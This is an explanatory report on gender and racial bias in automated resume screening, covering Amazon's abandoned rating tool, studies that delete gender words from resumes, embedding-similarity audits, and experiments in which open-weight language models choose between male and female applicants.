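In some job categories, recruiters contacted the under-represented gender at a higher rate. In childcare, where most of the CVs were women's, they contacted women at 0.73 times the rate of men. In executive management, where most were men's, they contacted women at 1.39 times the rate of men. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been compensating for the imbalance in each field, but differences in qualifications could have produced the same ratios.

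## Amazon's abandoned resume-rating system

In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had built and later abandoned software that rated job candidates and marked down resumes containing the word "women's". Researchers often cite the case as an example of software learning to favour men from past applications. But the report relied on unnamed insiders and Amazon published no test results, so nobody outside the company knows how large the bias was. Controlled research gives better evidence of how such bias can arise and why deleting names and pronouns does not reliably remove it.

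### What the insiders said

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) drew on accounts from five people who knew the project. Work began in 2014, and a team in Edinburgh grew to about a dozen people. The team wanted software to search the web for people worth recruiting and rate each candidate from one to five stars. One insider said the aim was to feed in 100 resumes, get back the top five and hire them.

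The team built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' resumes. The models learned from resumes that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015, the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

The models marked down resumes that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges, which the insiders did not name. One insider said the models also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' resumes, such as "executed" and "captured". They gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as programming.

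Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had identified, but could not rule out that they would discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017 because executives had lost hope in the project. The models also often recommended unqualified people, and their results were almost random, so Amazon might have abandoned them even if they had treated men and women alike.

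Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates." The insiders said recruiters had looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute this. It is therefore unclear whether any woman was denied a job because of the tool.

Dastin does not report how many stars a resume lost for containing the word "women's", how many resumes contained it, or how men's and women's average ratings compared. The report is consistent with a penalty of a tenth of a star or of three stars.

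Amazon later returned to automated screening. According to ERE's *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign* (2022), a leaked memo described a tool called Automated Applicant Evaluation, which the company had begun developing years earlier. Amazon says that for some roles it uses machine learning to advance applicants without waiting for a recruiter to read their resumes, and that recruiters review everyone else. It also says it monitors outcomes by gender and race, but gives no figures.

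### How a program could learn the penalty

A program that learns from old resumes needs an outcome to predict, called the target, such as whether a recruiter advanced the applicant. The program gives positive weights to terms that are more common on successful resumes than on rejected ones, and negative weights to terms that are less common. It then scores a new resume by combining the weights of the terms in that resume.

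If recruiters advanced fewer women than equally qualified men, the word "women's" will be more common on rejected resumes and get a negative weight as a proxy for gender, even if no recruiter objected to a women's chess club. A programming language that every applicant lists gets almost no weight, because it does not help separate successful applicants from rejected ones. That could be why Amazon's models gave more weight to verbs than to technical skills.

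However, the report does not say what outcome Amazon trained the models to predict. If they predicted recruiters' decisions, the male majority alone cannot explain the penalty. Suppose 800 men and 200 women applied and Amazon advanced 10 percent of each group. Resumes with the word "women's" would then have succeeded about as often as the others, so the models would not have learned to penalize the word. They would have learned a penalty only if women succeeded less often, because of bias or a difference in qualifications, or if the few resumes containing the word did badly by chance.

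Goodman's explanation for the ACLU, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, is that the models looked for candidates who resembled Amazon's existing engineers. If so, the male majority could be enough to make them favour men. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, write that the model had learned from past hiring that men were more likely to be hired. Both explanations fit what the insiders said.

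### Deleting the gender column

Suppose 100 men and 100 women with the same qualifications applied to an employer, and recruiters advanced 60 of the men and 20 of the women. A program trained on these decisions, with each applicant's gender as an input, will give every man a score of 60 and every woman a score of 20.

The developer then deletes the gender column and retrains the program. But 90 of the women's resumes and 10 of the men's contain wording typical of women. The recruiters ignored this wording, so it made no difference to an applicant's chances among applicants of the same gender.

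| Wording of the resume | Men advanced | Women advanced | Total advanced | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of women | 6 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 24 of 100 | 24 |
| Other | 54 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 56 of 100 | 56 |

The average score is now (90 × 56 + 10 × 24) ÷ 100 = 52.8 for men and (10 × 56 + 90 × 24) ÷ 100 = 27.2 for women. The gap has fallen from 40 points to 25.6, or 64 percent of its original size. The scores of the 10 men with wording typical of women have dropped from 60 to 24, while those of the 10 women without such wording have risen from 20 to 56.

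A shortlist can widen the gap left by the recruiters, who had picked 60 men and 20 women. If the employer fills 80 places at random from the resumes that score 56, it will pick 72 men and 8 women on average.

The size of the remaining gap depends on how well the other clues reveal gender. If the wording appeared on 70 of the women's resumes and 30 of the men's, the gap in average scores would shrink to 6.4 points, or 16 percent of the original.

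### Predicting occupations from biographies

In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues tested how deleting gender words affected programs simpler than today's language models. They collected 397,340 English-language biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. The first sentence of each biography named the person's occupation, and the programs had to predict it from the rest. They trained each type of program on the full text and again on a version without first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr".

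With the full text, the simplest program recognised 71 percent of the male surgeons but only 54.5 percent of the female ones. Women were 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test and 11.6 percent of those the program recognised, so a recruiter using it to find surgeons would have seen an even more male group than the one in the data. But in mostly female occupations, the program tended to recognise men less often than women.

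The target was the occupation stated in the biography, so no recruiter's prejudice affected it. The programs could use gender because it helped to predict occupation. A biography that describes medical work, for example, is less likely to be a surgeon's if it uses "she" than if it uses "he". When the researchers removed first names and swapped the other gender words, the simplest program changed its prediction for 5.5 percent of the biographies.

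Training the programs without gender words narrowed the gaps and hardly affected accuracy, but large gaps remained in some occupations. The programs still tended to favour whichever sex was the majority in an occupation. For the simplest program, the correlation between the gap and women's share of the occupation fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

The remaining text still contained clues to gender. Other programs, tested on equal numbers of men and women from each occupation, predicted gender correctly 65.5 to 68.2 percent of the time, close to the 70 percent in the weaker version of the numerical example. After the gender words were removed, one of the occupation programs also gave more weight to the word "women", which suggests that it was using the word as a proxy.

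Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in work, since men and women in the same occupation can specialise differently. Recognising a surgeon is also a different task from deciding whether to interview one. But small losses can add up if software makes several selections in a row. If a second program with the same recognition rates searched only the surgeons the first had found, women's share would fall to about 9 percent.

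The biographies became a standard test for later systems. For example, *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) used them to measure gender bias in language models trained to classify occupations.

### Gender clues in real resumes

Parasurama and Sedoc looked for similar clues in 709,000 resumes sent to eight American IT firms. They matched each man's resume with a woman's that showed similar experience, education and skills, which produced 174,000 pairs. They then removed names, email addresses, words such as "waitress", and hobbies.

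A language model could still tell men's resumes from women's fairly well. Given one of each, it would correctly identify the woman's about 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The figure was 80 percent when both people had applied for the same job. Clues to women's resumes included "ballet" and "Wellesley", a women's college, while clues to men's included "eagle" and "scout". Resumes written by language models also contain such clues, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026).

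The researchers then deleted the terms that best revealed gender, starting with the top 100. They could lower the figure to about 70 percent without making a separate screening program worse at predicting which applicants had received callbacks. Deleting 40,000 terms lowered it to 54 percent but made the screening program useless. These figures may overstate how well the deletions hid gender, because the team did not retrain the language model on the shortened resumes, and a retrained model might have found other clues. The study did not test whether the screening program favoured men.

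### Biased ratings and too few women

If past recruiters underrated women, the program's target, meaning the ratings it learns to predict, is biased. The developer then needs a better target, because adding more women's resumes rated by the same recruiters will only teach the program the penalty more precisely. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) trained a program on people who had been interviewed to predict who was then hired, rather than whom recruiters would choose to interview. This target depends less on the recruiter who first read the resume, but managers' biases can still affect it.

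A different problem arises when the ratings are fair but few women have applied. Suppose an employer advances 10 percent of applicants, and only five graduates of a women's college apply in ten years. Even if each of them has the same 10 percent chance as other applicants, there is a 59 percent chance that the employer will reject all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A program that learns from those rejections without allowing for the small sample will give the college's graduates lower ratings.

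More data would solve this problem. To get it, Li and colleagues tested adding a bonus to the scores of applicants whose backgrounds were unusual in the training data. The employer would then interview more of them and learn how they performed. The researchers simulated this on about 40,000 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science.

Women made up 34 percent of the applicants the company's recruiters chose to interview. They would have made up 41 percent of the program's choices without the bonus and 38 percent with it. Software that learns from past hiring therefore does not always favour men. Women were 33 percent of the company's applicants and 34 percent of its hires, so its overall hiring record showed no disadvantage for them. The bonus mattered much more for Black and Hispanic applicants. Their share of interviews was 9.4 percent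 under the recruiters, and would have been 4.2 percent under the program without the bonus and 24.3 percent with it.

Another remedy is to give successful women's resumes more weight in training, until women's success rate in the data matches men's. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that this can correct either biased ratings or a shortage of successful women in the data, but can fail when a sample is both biased and incomplete. Suppose 25 percent of men and 25 percent of women, or 30 of 120 women, are strong candidates. Recruiters wrongly rate 15 of the strong women as weak, and 60 of the 90 weaker women are missing from the data. The data then contain 15 women rated strong and 45 rated weak. Women's success rate is still 25 percent, the same as men's, so the method changes nothing even though half the strong women are rated weak.

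Blum and Stangl show that a different rule can work even then. It requires the program to recognise the same share of the men labelled as strong in the data as of the women labelled as strong. But their proof assumes unlimited data, and it assumes that equal shares of men and women are truly qualified, which an employer cannot check from biased ratings. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) reports that the performance of many fairness methods varied widely when researchers added both kinds of bias to the training data.

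## Resume ranking by text similarity: the University of Washington audit

In 2024, two researchers at the University of Washington tested three language models that can rank resumes by how closely they match a job description. Men's names did significantly better than women's in 14 of 27 statistical tests, and women's names did better in three. These results are shares of tests, though summaries of the study often make them sound like the shares of men and women selected. The differences between men's and women's results in those tests may be small. Later research found that some other models of the same kind favour women.

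### How similarity ranks resumes

Unlike Amazon's method, ranking by similarity doesn't need records of past hiring. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar numbers. The software makes an embedding of the job description and one of each resume, then ranks the resumes by how closely they match the job description. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) says that recruitment systems increasingly use this method instead of keyword matching.

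The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity = (*r* · *d*) ÷ (|*r*| × |*d*|)

Here *r* is the resume's list and *d* is the job description's. To get *r* · *d*, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the products. The length of a list, |*r*| or |*d*|, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A similarity of 1 is the closest possible match.

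Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the job description becomes (2, 3, 1), and a resume headed "John Williams" becomes (3, 3, 1). Then *r* · *d* is 6 + 9 + 1 = 16, the lengths are √19 and √14, and the similarity is about 0.981. Changing the name to "Sarah Williams" changes the last number slightly:

| Resume | Embedding | Similarity to the job |
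|---|---|---|
| Headed "John Williams" | (3, 3, 1) | 0.981 |
| A rival applicant's | (2, 2, 1) | 0.980 |
| Headed "Sarah Williams" | (3, 3, 0.8) | 0.978 |

Changing the name from John to Sarah lowers the resume's score by only 0.003, but that moves it from above the rival's resume to below it. A recruiter who reads only the top resume would not see Sarah's.

A name can have this effect because the model converts the whole text at once, including the name. *What is in a name?* (2025) gives an example in which two OpenAI embedding models gave more weight to shared names than to a shared plot when comparing stories.

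Resumes and their embeddings still contain clues to gender after names and pronouns are deleted. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested nine embedding models and found that programs could still identify synthetic applicants' gender with 75 to 80 percent accuracy. But an embedding that contains these clues favours men only if the numbers associated with men bring a resume closer to the job description.

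### The experiment

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which were among the best freely available embedding models in April 2024. All three are based on the language model Mistral 7B, and SFR is a further-trained version of E5, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between three unrelated models.

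The researchers took 554 resumes and 571 job descriptions from public datasets, covering nine occupations. They first ranked the resumes without names. Resumes from the same occupation as the job description scored 0.0437 higher on average than resumes from other occupations, so the method could at least distinguish between occupations.

They then put a name at the top of each resume. The surname was always Williams, which is common among both Black and White Americans. The first names came from a database of how people perceive names, with 20 each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. This produced 80 versions of every resume.

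Language models can treat rare names differently from common ones, so the researchers also checked how often each first name appeared in a public collection of text. They chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black men's names, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations in the United States.

For each job description, the researchers selected the 10 percent of resumes with the highest similarity. The 20 teachers' resumes, for example, had 1,600 versions, so 160 were selected for each teaching job. If names made no difference, about half of the selected resumes would have men's names. The researchers used a chi-square test to check whether the actual split was further from half than chance would explain. They ran 27 tests, one for each model in each occupation.

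### Shares of tests, not of applicants

| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 51.9% of tests | 11.1% | 37% |
| White and Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| Black men and Black women | 14.8% | 66.7% | 18.5% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26% |
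| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first row means that men's names took significantly more places in 14 tests, women's names did in three, and there was no significant difference in ten. The race figures in the second row cannot all be shares of 27 tests, although the paper describes them that way, because 8.6 percent of 27 is 2.3, which is not a whole number. They may include tests at other cut-offs.

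These percentages are the share of tests in which one group's names did significantly better, not the share of resumes selected. Some summaries are easy to misread on this point. The law firm Fisher Phillips told employers that resumes with White-associated names "were preferred 85% of the time", which sounds as if White applicants won 85 percent of the contests. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024) used similar wording. The researchers' own summary for the Brookings Institution, Wilson and Caliskan (2025), *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, states that resumes with Black men's names "were selected only 14.8% of the time" compared with those of Black women. Black men's names did significantly better in 14.8 percent of those tests, and the models still selected some resumes with Black men's names in the rest.

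A finding that men were ahead in 51.9 percent of tests could describe very different outcomes. Suppose every test had the same number of places. If the favoured gender took 52 percent of them whenever there was a significant difference, men would hold 50.8 percent of all places. If the favoured gender took 70 percent, men would hold 58.1 percent.

### How large the gaps might be

Wilson and Caliskan show the differences in selection rates only in charts. Their appendix reports that men's resumes had significantly higher average similarity scores in only two of the nine occupations, accounting and miscellaneous management. This suggests that the effect of gender on scores was usually small, although a gap can still appear among the top 10 percent when the averages are close.

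The smallest gap the tests could detect depends on how the researchers counted places. With the 160 places for one teaching job, a split of 93 men to 67 women would be just enough to be significant, with selection rates of 11.6 percent for men and 8.4 percent for women. But there were 52 teaching jobs and only one test per model, so each test probably combined the jobs. If it counted all 8,320 places separately, a split of 4,250 men to 4,070 women would be enough, with selection rates of 10.2 and 9.8 percent.

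Counting the places separately would also overstate the evidence, because the same 20 resumes compete for every teaching job. If a model happens to place one resume higher under a man's name, it may do so for many similar jobs. When Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested each job ad separately in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, the mix of race and gender groups among the top resumes was significantly uneven for 3.66 percent of ads. When they pooled the ads in each occupation, it was uneven for 30.68 percent of occupations. They attribute the increase mainly to the sensitivity of the test.

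Yadav, who works for the staffing company Randstad, found a more extreme case in an early version of her own analysis. It treated up to 290 million pairs of biographies as independent, although they came from only a few thousand people. This made a difference of 0.0046 in average similarity appear to be overwhelming evidence.

### Men ahead overall, but not within each race

The comparisons within each race do not match the overall male advantage. Seven tests favoured White women's names over White men's, and five favoured the men's. Eighteen tests favoured Black women's names over Black men's, and four favoured the men's. With the races combined, however, 14 tests favoured men's names and three favoured women's.

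Wilson and Caliskan treat such results as evidence that bias against a combination of race and gender is not simply the sum of two separate biases. That does not explain how men could lead overall while trailing more often within both races. One possible reason is that the cut-off fell in a different place. Suppose the eight highest-scoring versions of a resume all have White names, with three women at the top followed by five men. The top 10 percent of the 40 White versions is the first four, three of them women, while the top 10 percent of all 80 versions is the first eight, five of them men.

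The researchers do not say whether this happened. If it did, the male advantage would depend on how many resumes the employer shortlists and which other names are in the pool. The harm to Black men is more consistent, since their names lost all 27 tests against White men's and most against Black women's.

### Name frequency and resume length

Even the racial result depended on how common the names were. When the researchers replaced the White names with ones about as common as the Black names, Black names were favoured in 51.9 percent of tests and White names in 22.2 percent. It isn't clear which set of White names is better. The original, more common names are more realistic because Black Americans are a minority, but they mix the effect of race with the effect of how common a name is.

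The audit does not report an equivalent reversal for gender. In its name lists, the typical White man's name was about as common as the typical White woman's, but the typical Black man's name was more than three times as common as the typical Black woman's. If the models simply favoured common names, they should have favoured Black men over Black women, but they mostly did the opposite. The frequency counts are also crude, because "May", "Hope" and "Grant" are ordinary words as well as names.

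The researchers also tested resumes that contained only a name and a job title, where the name should matter more because there is so little other text. The number of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 17 to 23. Men were still favoured in 14 of them, while the number favouring women rose from three to nine. Real resumes are much longer, so this experiment tests how names affect embeddings and does not give a realistic picture of screening.

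### Female-dominated occupations

Unlike human recruiters, the embedding models did not tend to favour women for jobs mostly held by women. Women hold 76.5 percent of human resources jobs, the largest share among the nine occupations, but no model significantly favoured women's names there. Only three tests significantly favoured women's names, all with GritLM, and they were for engineers, sales workers, and marketing and sales managers. Only 15.4 percent of engineers are women, the smallest share in the study. Men's names had higher average scores in accounting, where 57 percent of workers are women.

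Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat male and White names as a default, whatever the job. This fits E5 and SFR better than GritLM, since E5 and SFR never significantly favoured women in the overall gender tests. But human resources was the only strongly female-dominated occupation tested, and it had 22 resumes. The study did not include nursing or childcare, where human recruiters' preference for women is easier to see.

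### Other embedding models favour different groups

Seshadri and colleagues ran a similar test on four commercial embedding models, two from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral AI. They used 1,175 resumes from the same public collection as Wilson and Caliskan, and 525 that a language model had written. Each group had 100 first names, again with the surname Williams.

For the language model's resumes, the favoured group depended on the embedding model. With Mistral's model, White men were the largest group in the top 10 percent for 72.73 percent of job ads, and White women were the largest group for 5.19 percent. With Cohere's model, White women were the largest group for 48.05 percent of ads and Black men for 3.90 percent.

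The researchers then took the five highest-ranked resumes for each job and changed only the names. With Mistral's model, 63 percent of men's resumes dropped out of the top five when given a woman's name, compared with 28 percent of women's resumes given a man's name. With the other three models, resumes dropped out more often when a woman's name was changed to a man's than the reverse. Embedding models therefore do not all favour men, although Mistral's strongly did in this test.

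Much of the change in rankings was unrelated to gender. Replacing a name with another from the same race and gender group pushed about as many resumes out of the top results as changing the gender did. With Mistral's model, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73 percent of the top-five resumes. Counting only how many resumes move can therefore make instability look like gender bias. But instability alone would not explain why women's names lowered resumes' rankings so much more than men's names did in Mistral's model.

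In some languages, the job title also reveals gender. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) tested five embedding models in German, Spanish, French and Portuguese. When the list being searched used masculine titles, the models matched masculine titles to it more accurately than feminine ones in 19 of 20 comparisons. The Spanish words for lawyer, *abogado* (male) and *abogada* (female), produced different rankings. A database of masculine job titles could therefore put women at a disadvantage even if the software never receives their names.

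### From test models to employers' software

No evidence shows which employers, if any, used the three models that Wilson and Caliskan tested. The university's announcement cites an estimate that 99 percent of Fortune 500 companies use some automation in hiring, but that estimate covers many kinds of software.

Vendors can also train an embedding model further on their own data, which may change its bias. *ConFit v2* (2025) describes a resume-matching model trained mostly on men's resumes (72 percent). Including gender information in the training data widened the gender gap in its rankings by about 10 percent.

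A test by employees of the staffing company ManpowerGroup, reported in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), was more reassuring. It used 100 synthetic candidates, five jobs and an embedding model trained further for matching. Adding clues to gender, age, disability and other traits did not change the candidates' scores or places on the shortlist by more than the tolerance the researchers had set. Some measures of rank stability and ranking quality were borderline, including one for resumes with no added clues. The test was small, and a result within the tolerance does not rule out an effect.

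Results for similarity rankings do not necessarily apply to language models that write a judgement of each applicant. According to Gao and colleagues, most of these models have slightly favoured women since 2024.

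## Open-weight models choosing between a man and a woman

In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) asked six open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, to choose between an equally qualified man and woman for each of 332,044 job ads. They conclude that most of the models favoured men, but three of the six chose women more often, and one almost always chose whichever applicant the prompt listed first. The evidence is better that the models matched men and women to different occupations. The models saw no resumes, so it is hard to say how much either tendency would matter in real screening.

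### Six models and one question

The ads appeared on the Indian government's National Career Services portal between July 2020 and November 2022, and 93 percent were for jobs in services. The models all date from 2024 and are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Rochana Chaturvedi told The Register (2025) that nobody knows for certain which companies use them, because companies rarely disclose this.

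For each ad, the researchers gave the model the job title and description and told it that two applicants, Mr. X and Ms. X, had the same skills and background. They asked which one it would call for an interview and allowed only one name as an answer. "Mr." and "Ms." signal gender without the hints about class or race that a first name can carry.

The female callback rate is the share of answers that named Ms. X, leaving out the ads for which the model made no clear choice. The researchers also reversed the order of the two applicants:

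| Model | Women chosen, man listed first | Women chosen, woman listed first | Average | No clear choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral (Mistral AI) | 1.4% | 99.9% | 51% | about 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (Alibaba) | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1 (Meta) | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41% | 5.9% |
| Granite-3.1 (IBM) | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3 (Meta) | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-2 (Google) | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93% | 1.5% |

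The last column covers the original order only. Ministral's rate was 1.4 percent because the model was choosing the first name on the list, not because it strongly preferred men. Averaged over both orders, only Qwen and Llama-3.1 favoured men, so it is wrong to conclude that most models did. Because order made almost no difference to Llama-3.1's overall rate, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used that model for their more detailed analyses.

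About 2 percent of the ads stated a preference for men or women, and the models usually followed it. Llama-3.1 chose the man for 87 percent of the ads with a stated preference for men and the woman for 90 percent of those with a stated preference for women.

### Sorting by occupation

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used the dissimilarity index to measure how far each model sorted men and women into different occupations:

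*D* = ½ × Σ |*f*ₒ ÷ *F* − *m*ₒ ÷ *M*|

Here *F* is the number of ads for which the model chose the woman, and *f*ₒ is the number of those in a given occupation. *M* and *m*ₒ are the same counts for men, and Σ adds up the differences across all occupations.

Suppose a model chooses women for 70 care jobs and 30 building jobs, and men for 40 care jobs and 60 building jobs. The index is ½ × (|0.7 − 0.4| + |0.3 − 0.6|) = 0.3, or 30 percent. This means 30 percent of the women's jobs would have to change from care to building to match the men's distribution. A model that chose women for 90 percent of the ads in every occupation would score zero, despite its strong overall preference for women.

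Based on the models' own answers, the index ranged from 8 percent for Llama-3.1 to 50 percent for Ministral. These figures are hard to compare because Ministral chose so few women, and mostly for ads that specified a woman. The researchers therefore used the probability each model assigned to "Mr." or "Ms." and set a separate cut-off for each model so that women would get half the callbacks. The index then ranged from about 21 percent for Granite and Qwen to 38 percent for Gemma.

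Llama-3.1's score rose to about 25 percent. Its own answers had followed its probabilities only loosely, and this randomness had spread men and women more evenly across occupations. The low score on those answers therefore understated the model's association between gender and occupation.

Llama-3.1 chose women for 31 percent of construction and mining jobs and 36 percent of production jobs, compared with 47 percent of jobs in community and social service and 50 percent in personal care. The model therefore only partly sorted men and women into different occupations, and even in personal care it chose women no more often than men. The pattern remained when the researchers removed ads that stated a gender preference.

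Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi compared the model's choices with how often employers on the portal asked for women, instead of classifying occupations by their share of female workers. Across broad occupational groups the correlation was 0.84, or 0.68 when groups with more ads were given more weight. It was positive for the other models too. Human recruiters show a similar pattern, unlike the embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested.

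### The pay in the jobs

Just over a third of the ads gave a salary range. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used the midpoint of each range to compare pay in the jobs for which each model chose women with pay in those for which it chose men. They report the gaps in log points. Small gaps are close to percentages, so 4 log points is about 4 percent, but a gap of 84 log points means pay that is 57 percent lower.

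| Model | Pay in women's jobs compared with men's, model's own answers | Pay gap when women get half the callbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 19.9 log points higher | 84 lower |
| Qwen-2.5 | No difference | 14 lower |
| Llama-3.1 | 4.1 lower | 9 lower |
| Granite-3.1 | 16.0 lower | 9 lower |
| Llama-3 | 13.8 higher | 15 higher |
| Gemma-2 | 22.7 lower | 65 lower |

Gemma, Granite and Llama-3.1 chose women for lower-paid jobs on both measures, and Llama-3 chose them for higher-paid jobs on both. Qwen showed a gap only after the adjustment.

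Ministral's result reversed. The first figure covers only the very few ads for which it chose a woman. The second describes a hypothetical recruiter that uses Ministral's probabilities but picks women for half the jobs, far more often than Ministral did. The 84-point gap may reflect associations in the model, but it does not describe the model's actual choices.

The researchers also tested whether occupation and state explained the pay gap for Llama-3.1. Across the 89,660 ads with enough information, the jobs for which the model chose women paid 3 log points less than those for which it chose men. Within the same occupation and state, they paid 3.4 log points more. Llama-3.1 had chosen women more often in lower-paying occupations or states, but for the better-paid jobs within them.

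The remaining advantage arose mainly because the model favoured women for full-time jobs over internships and part-time work. Once the researchers also controlled for job type, required education and experience, and employer type, the gap was 0.3 log points against women, indistinguishable from zero.

Llama-3.1 therefore did not steer women towards worse-paid versions of the same job. But holding occupation constant removes the effect of sorting women into lower-paid occupations, one of the main ways a screening tool could reduce their pay. The 3-point gap is the better estimate of the overall difference, and the later figures help explain it.

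### Wording in the ads

Llama-3.1's choices also varied with the skills and words in an ad. It was 7.6 percentage points more likely to choose a woman when an ad mentioned career counselling and 5.6 points more likely when one mentioned writing. It was 1.6 to 4.5 points less likely to choose a woman when an ad mentioned skills such as web development, accounting and, more surprisingly, cooking and hospitality.

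The researchers then trained a program to use the individual words in an ad to predict how likely the model was to choose a woman. The program accounted for about half the variation in ads it had not been trained on. Words about empathy, honesty and flexible hours predicted a higher chance of choosing a woman, while words about aggression, supervision, travel and night shifts predicted a higher chance of choosing a man.

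Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi describe this as strong alignment with traditional stereotypes. Many of the examples fit, but overall the model's gendered words correlated only weakly with the words employers use when they ask for men or women (0.095) and with words that attract more female applicants (0.158).

This analysis cannot separate the effect of wording from the effect of the job itself, since ads for night guards and ads for counsellors differ in both. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied to Recruitment*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) deliberately varied the wording, writing 20 ads with assertive words such as "competitive" and 20 with cooperative words such as "supportive". They then asked six small open-weight models how strongly they would recommend each job to a man or a woman with the same profile.

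On a scale of 1 to 10, women scored 6.72 for the assertive ads and 7.53 for the cooperative ones. Men scored 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that could be due to chance. Men therefore led by 0.13 points in the assertive ads, and women led by 0.42 in the cooperative ones. This looks at least as much like an advantage for women in cooperative jobs as like the penalty in assertive ones that Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe.

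The assertive ads were also for different jobs, such as sales strategist rather than patient care coordinator. Hiding the job titles reduced the difference between women's scores only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.69, but the descriptions were still for different jobs. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen if an employer reworded an ad without changing the job.

### Assigned personalities and historical figures

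Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also tested whether instructions about the recruiter's personality changed Llama-3.1's choices. They put a personality description before the question, using high and low versions of the five traits that psychologists commonly measure: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability.

Given a description of a very open person, the model chose women 95 percent of the time. Given a description of a disagreeable one, it declined to choose in 64 percent of cases, often on the ground that choosing by gender would be discriminatory. For the ads where it did choose, it chose women 11 percent of the time.

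The researchers report that instructing models to adopt disagreeable personas reduced stereotyping. When they set the cut-off to give women half the callbacks, the dissimilarity index fell from about 25 to 14 percent, but the pay gap against women became roughly four times as wide.

They then told the model to imagine it was one of 99 historical figures. This raised the female callback rate for all but four of the figures, reaching 99 percent for the women's rights advocate Mary Wollstonecraft. The model declined to choose for 99 percent of the ads when imagining it was Adolf Hitler, and for under 1 percent when imagining it was William Shakespeare.

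These experiments show how much a bias measurement depends on the prompt, though they are little guide to how real recruiters with such personalities behave. Given the same ads, the same model could appear to favour either sex overwhelmingly. An employer that adds a few lines about its ideal recruiter may therefore get a different bias from the one an auditor measured.

### What a choice without resumes can show

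The applicants in the prompt differed in almost nothing but gender and the order of their names. In ordinary screening, differences between resumes could outweigh a small preference. Suppose a program scores applicants in whole points and then adds half a point for men. If a man and a woman have identical resumes, the man wins every time. If resumes differ and only 5 percent of pairs tie on merit, the bonus decides only those pairs. If men and women win equally often in the other pairs, men win 52.5 percent of the time overall, which is a callback gap of 5 percentage points.

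Llama-3.1 chose men 59 percent of the time and women 41 percent, a gap of 18 points. With full profiles, Gao and colleagues measured a gap of under 2 points for GPT-3.5-turbo, and most newer models slightly favoured women. The amount of information the models were given may be one reason why the gaps in the open-weight models were so large.

Forcing a choice can also create differences that disappear when the model can declare a tie. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on pairs of nearly identical resumes, some with hints of the applicant's ethnicity. With ties allowed, seven of the models declared one in at least 94 percent of pairs. Without that option, the models mostly chose the resume listed first, and one comparison with Anglo applicants gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold.

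Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models returned a tie for every set of applications with identical content, whether the applicants had names suggesting different races or just different hobbies. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties because, they argued, forbidding them would leave the order of the applicants as the only systematic influence on the answers.

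That describes Ministral well, but not all the models in the Indian study. Whichever candidate came first, Qwen chose men more than 80 percent of the time and Gemma chose women more than 87 percent of the time. Order alone also cannot explain why Llama-3.1 chose more women for care jobs than for construction jobs, since the man came first in every prompt. The forced choice revealed associations with gender, even if it exaggerated their practical effect.

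Asking a model to compare two people can also reveal associations that don't appear when it is asked about one. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 usually agreed that a female student should study science. But when they asked it to choose which of Julia and Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management, it tended to give Ben the management workshop. This task invites stereotyping more than a hiring decision does, because the model must give each person a role, while a recruiter doesn't have to find another job for the rejected applicant.

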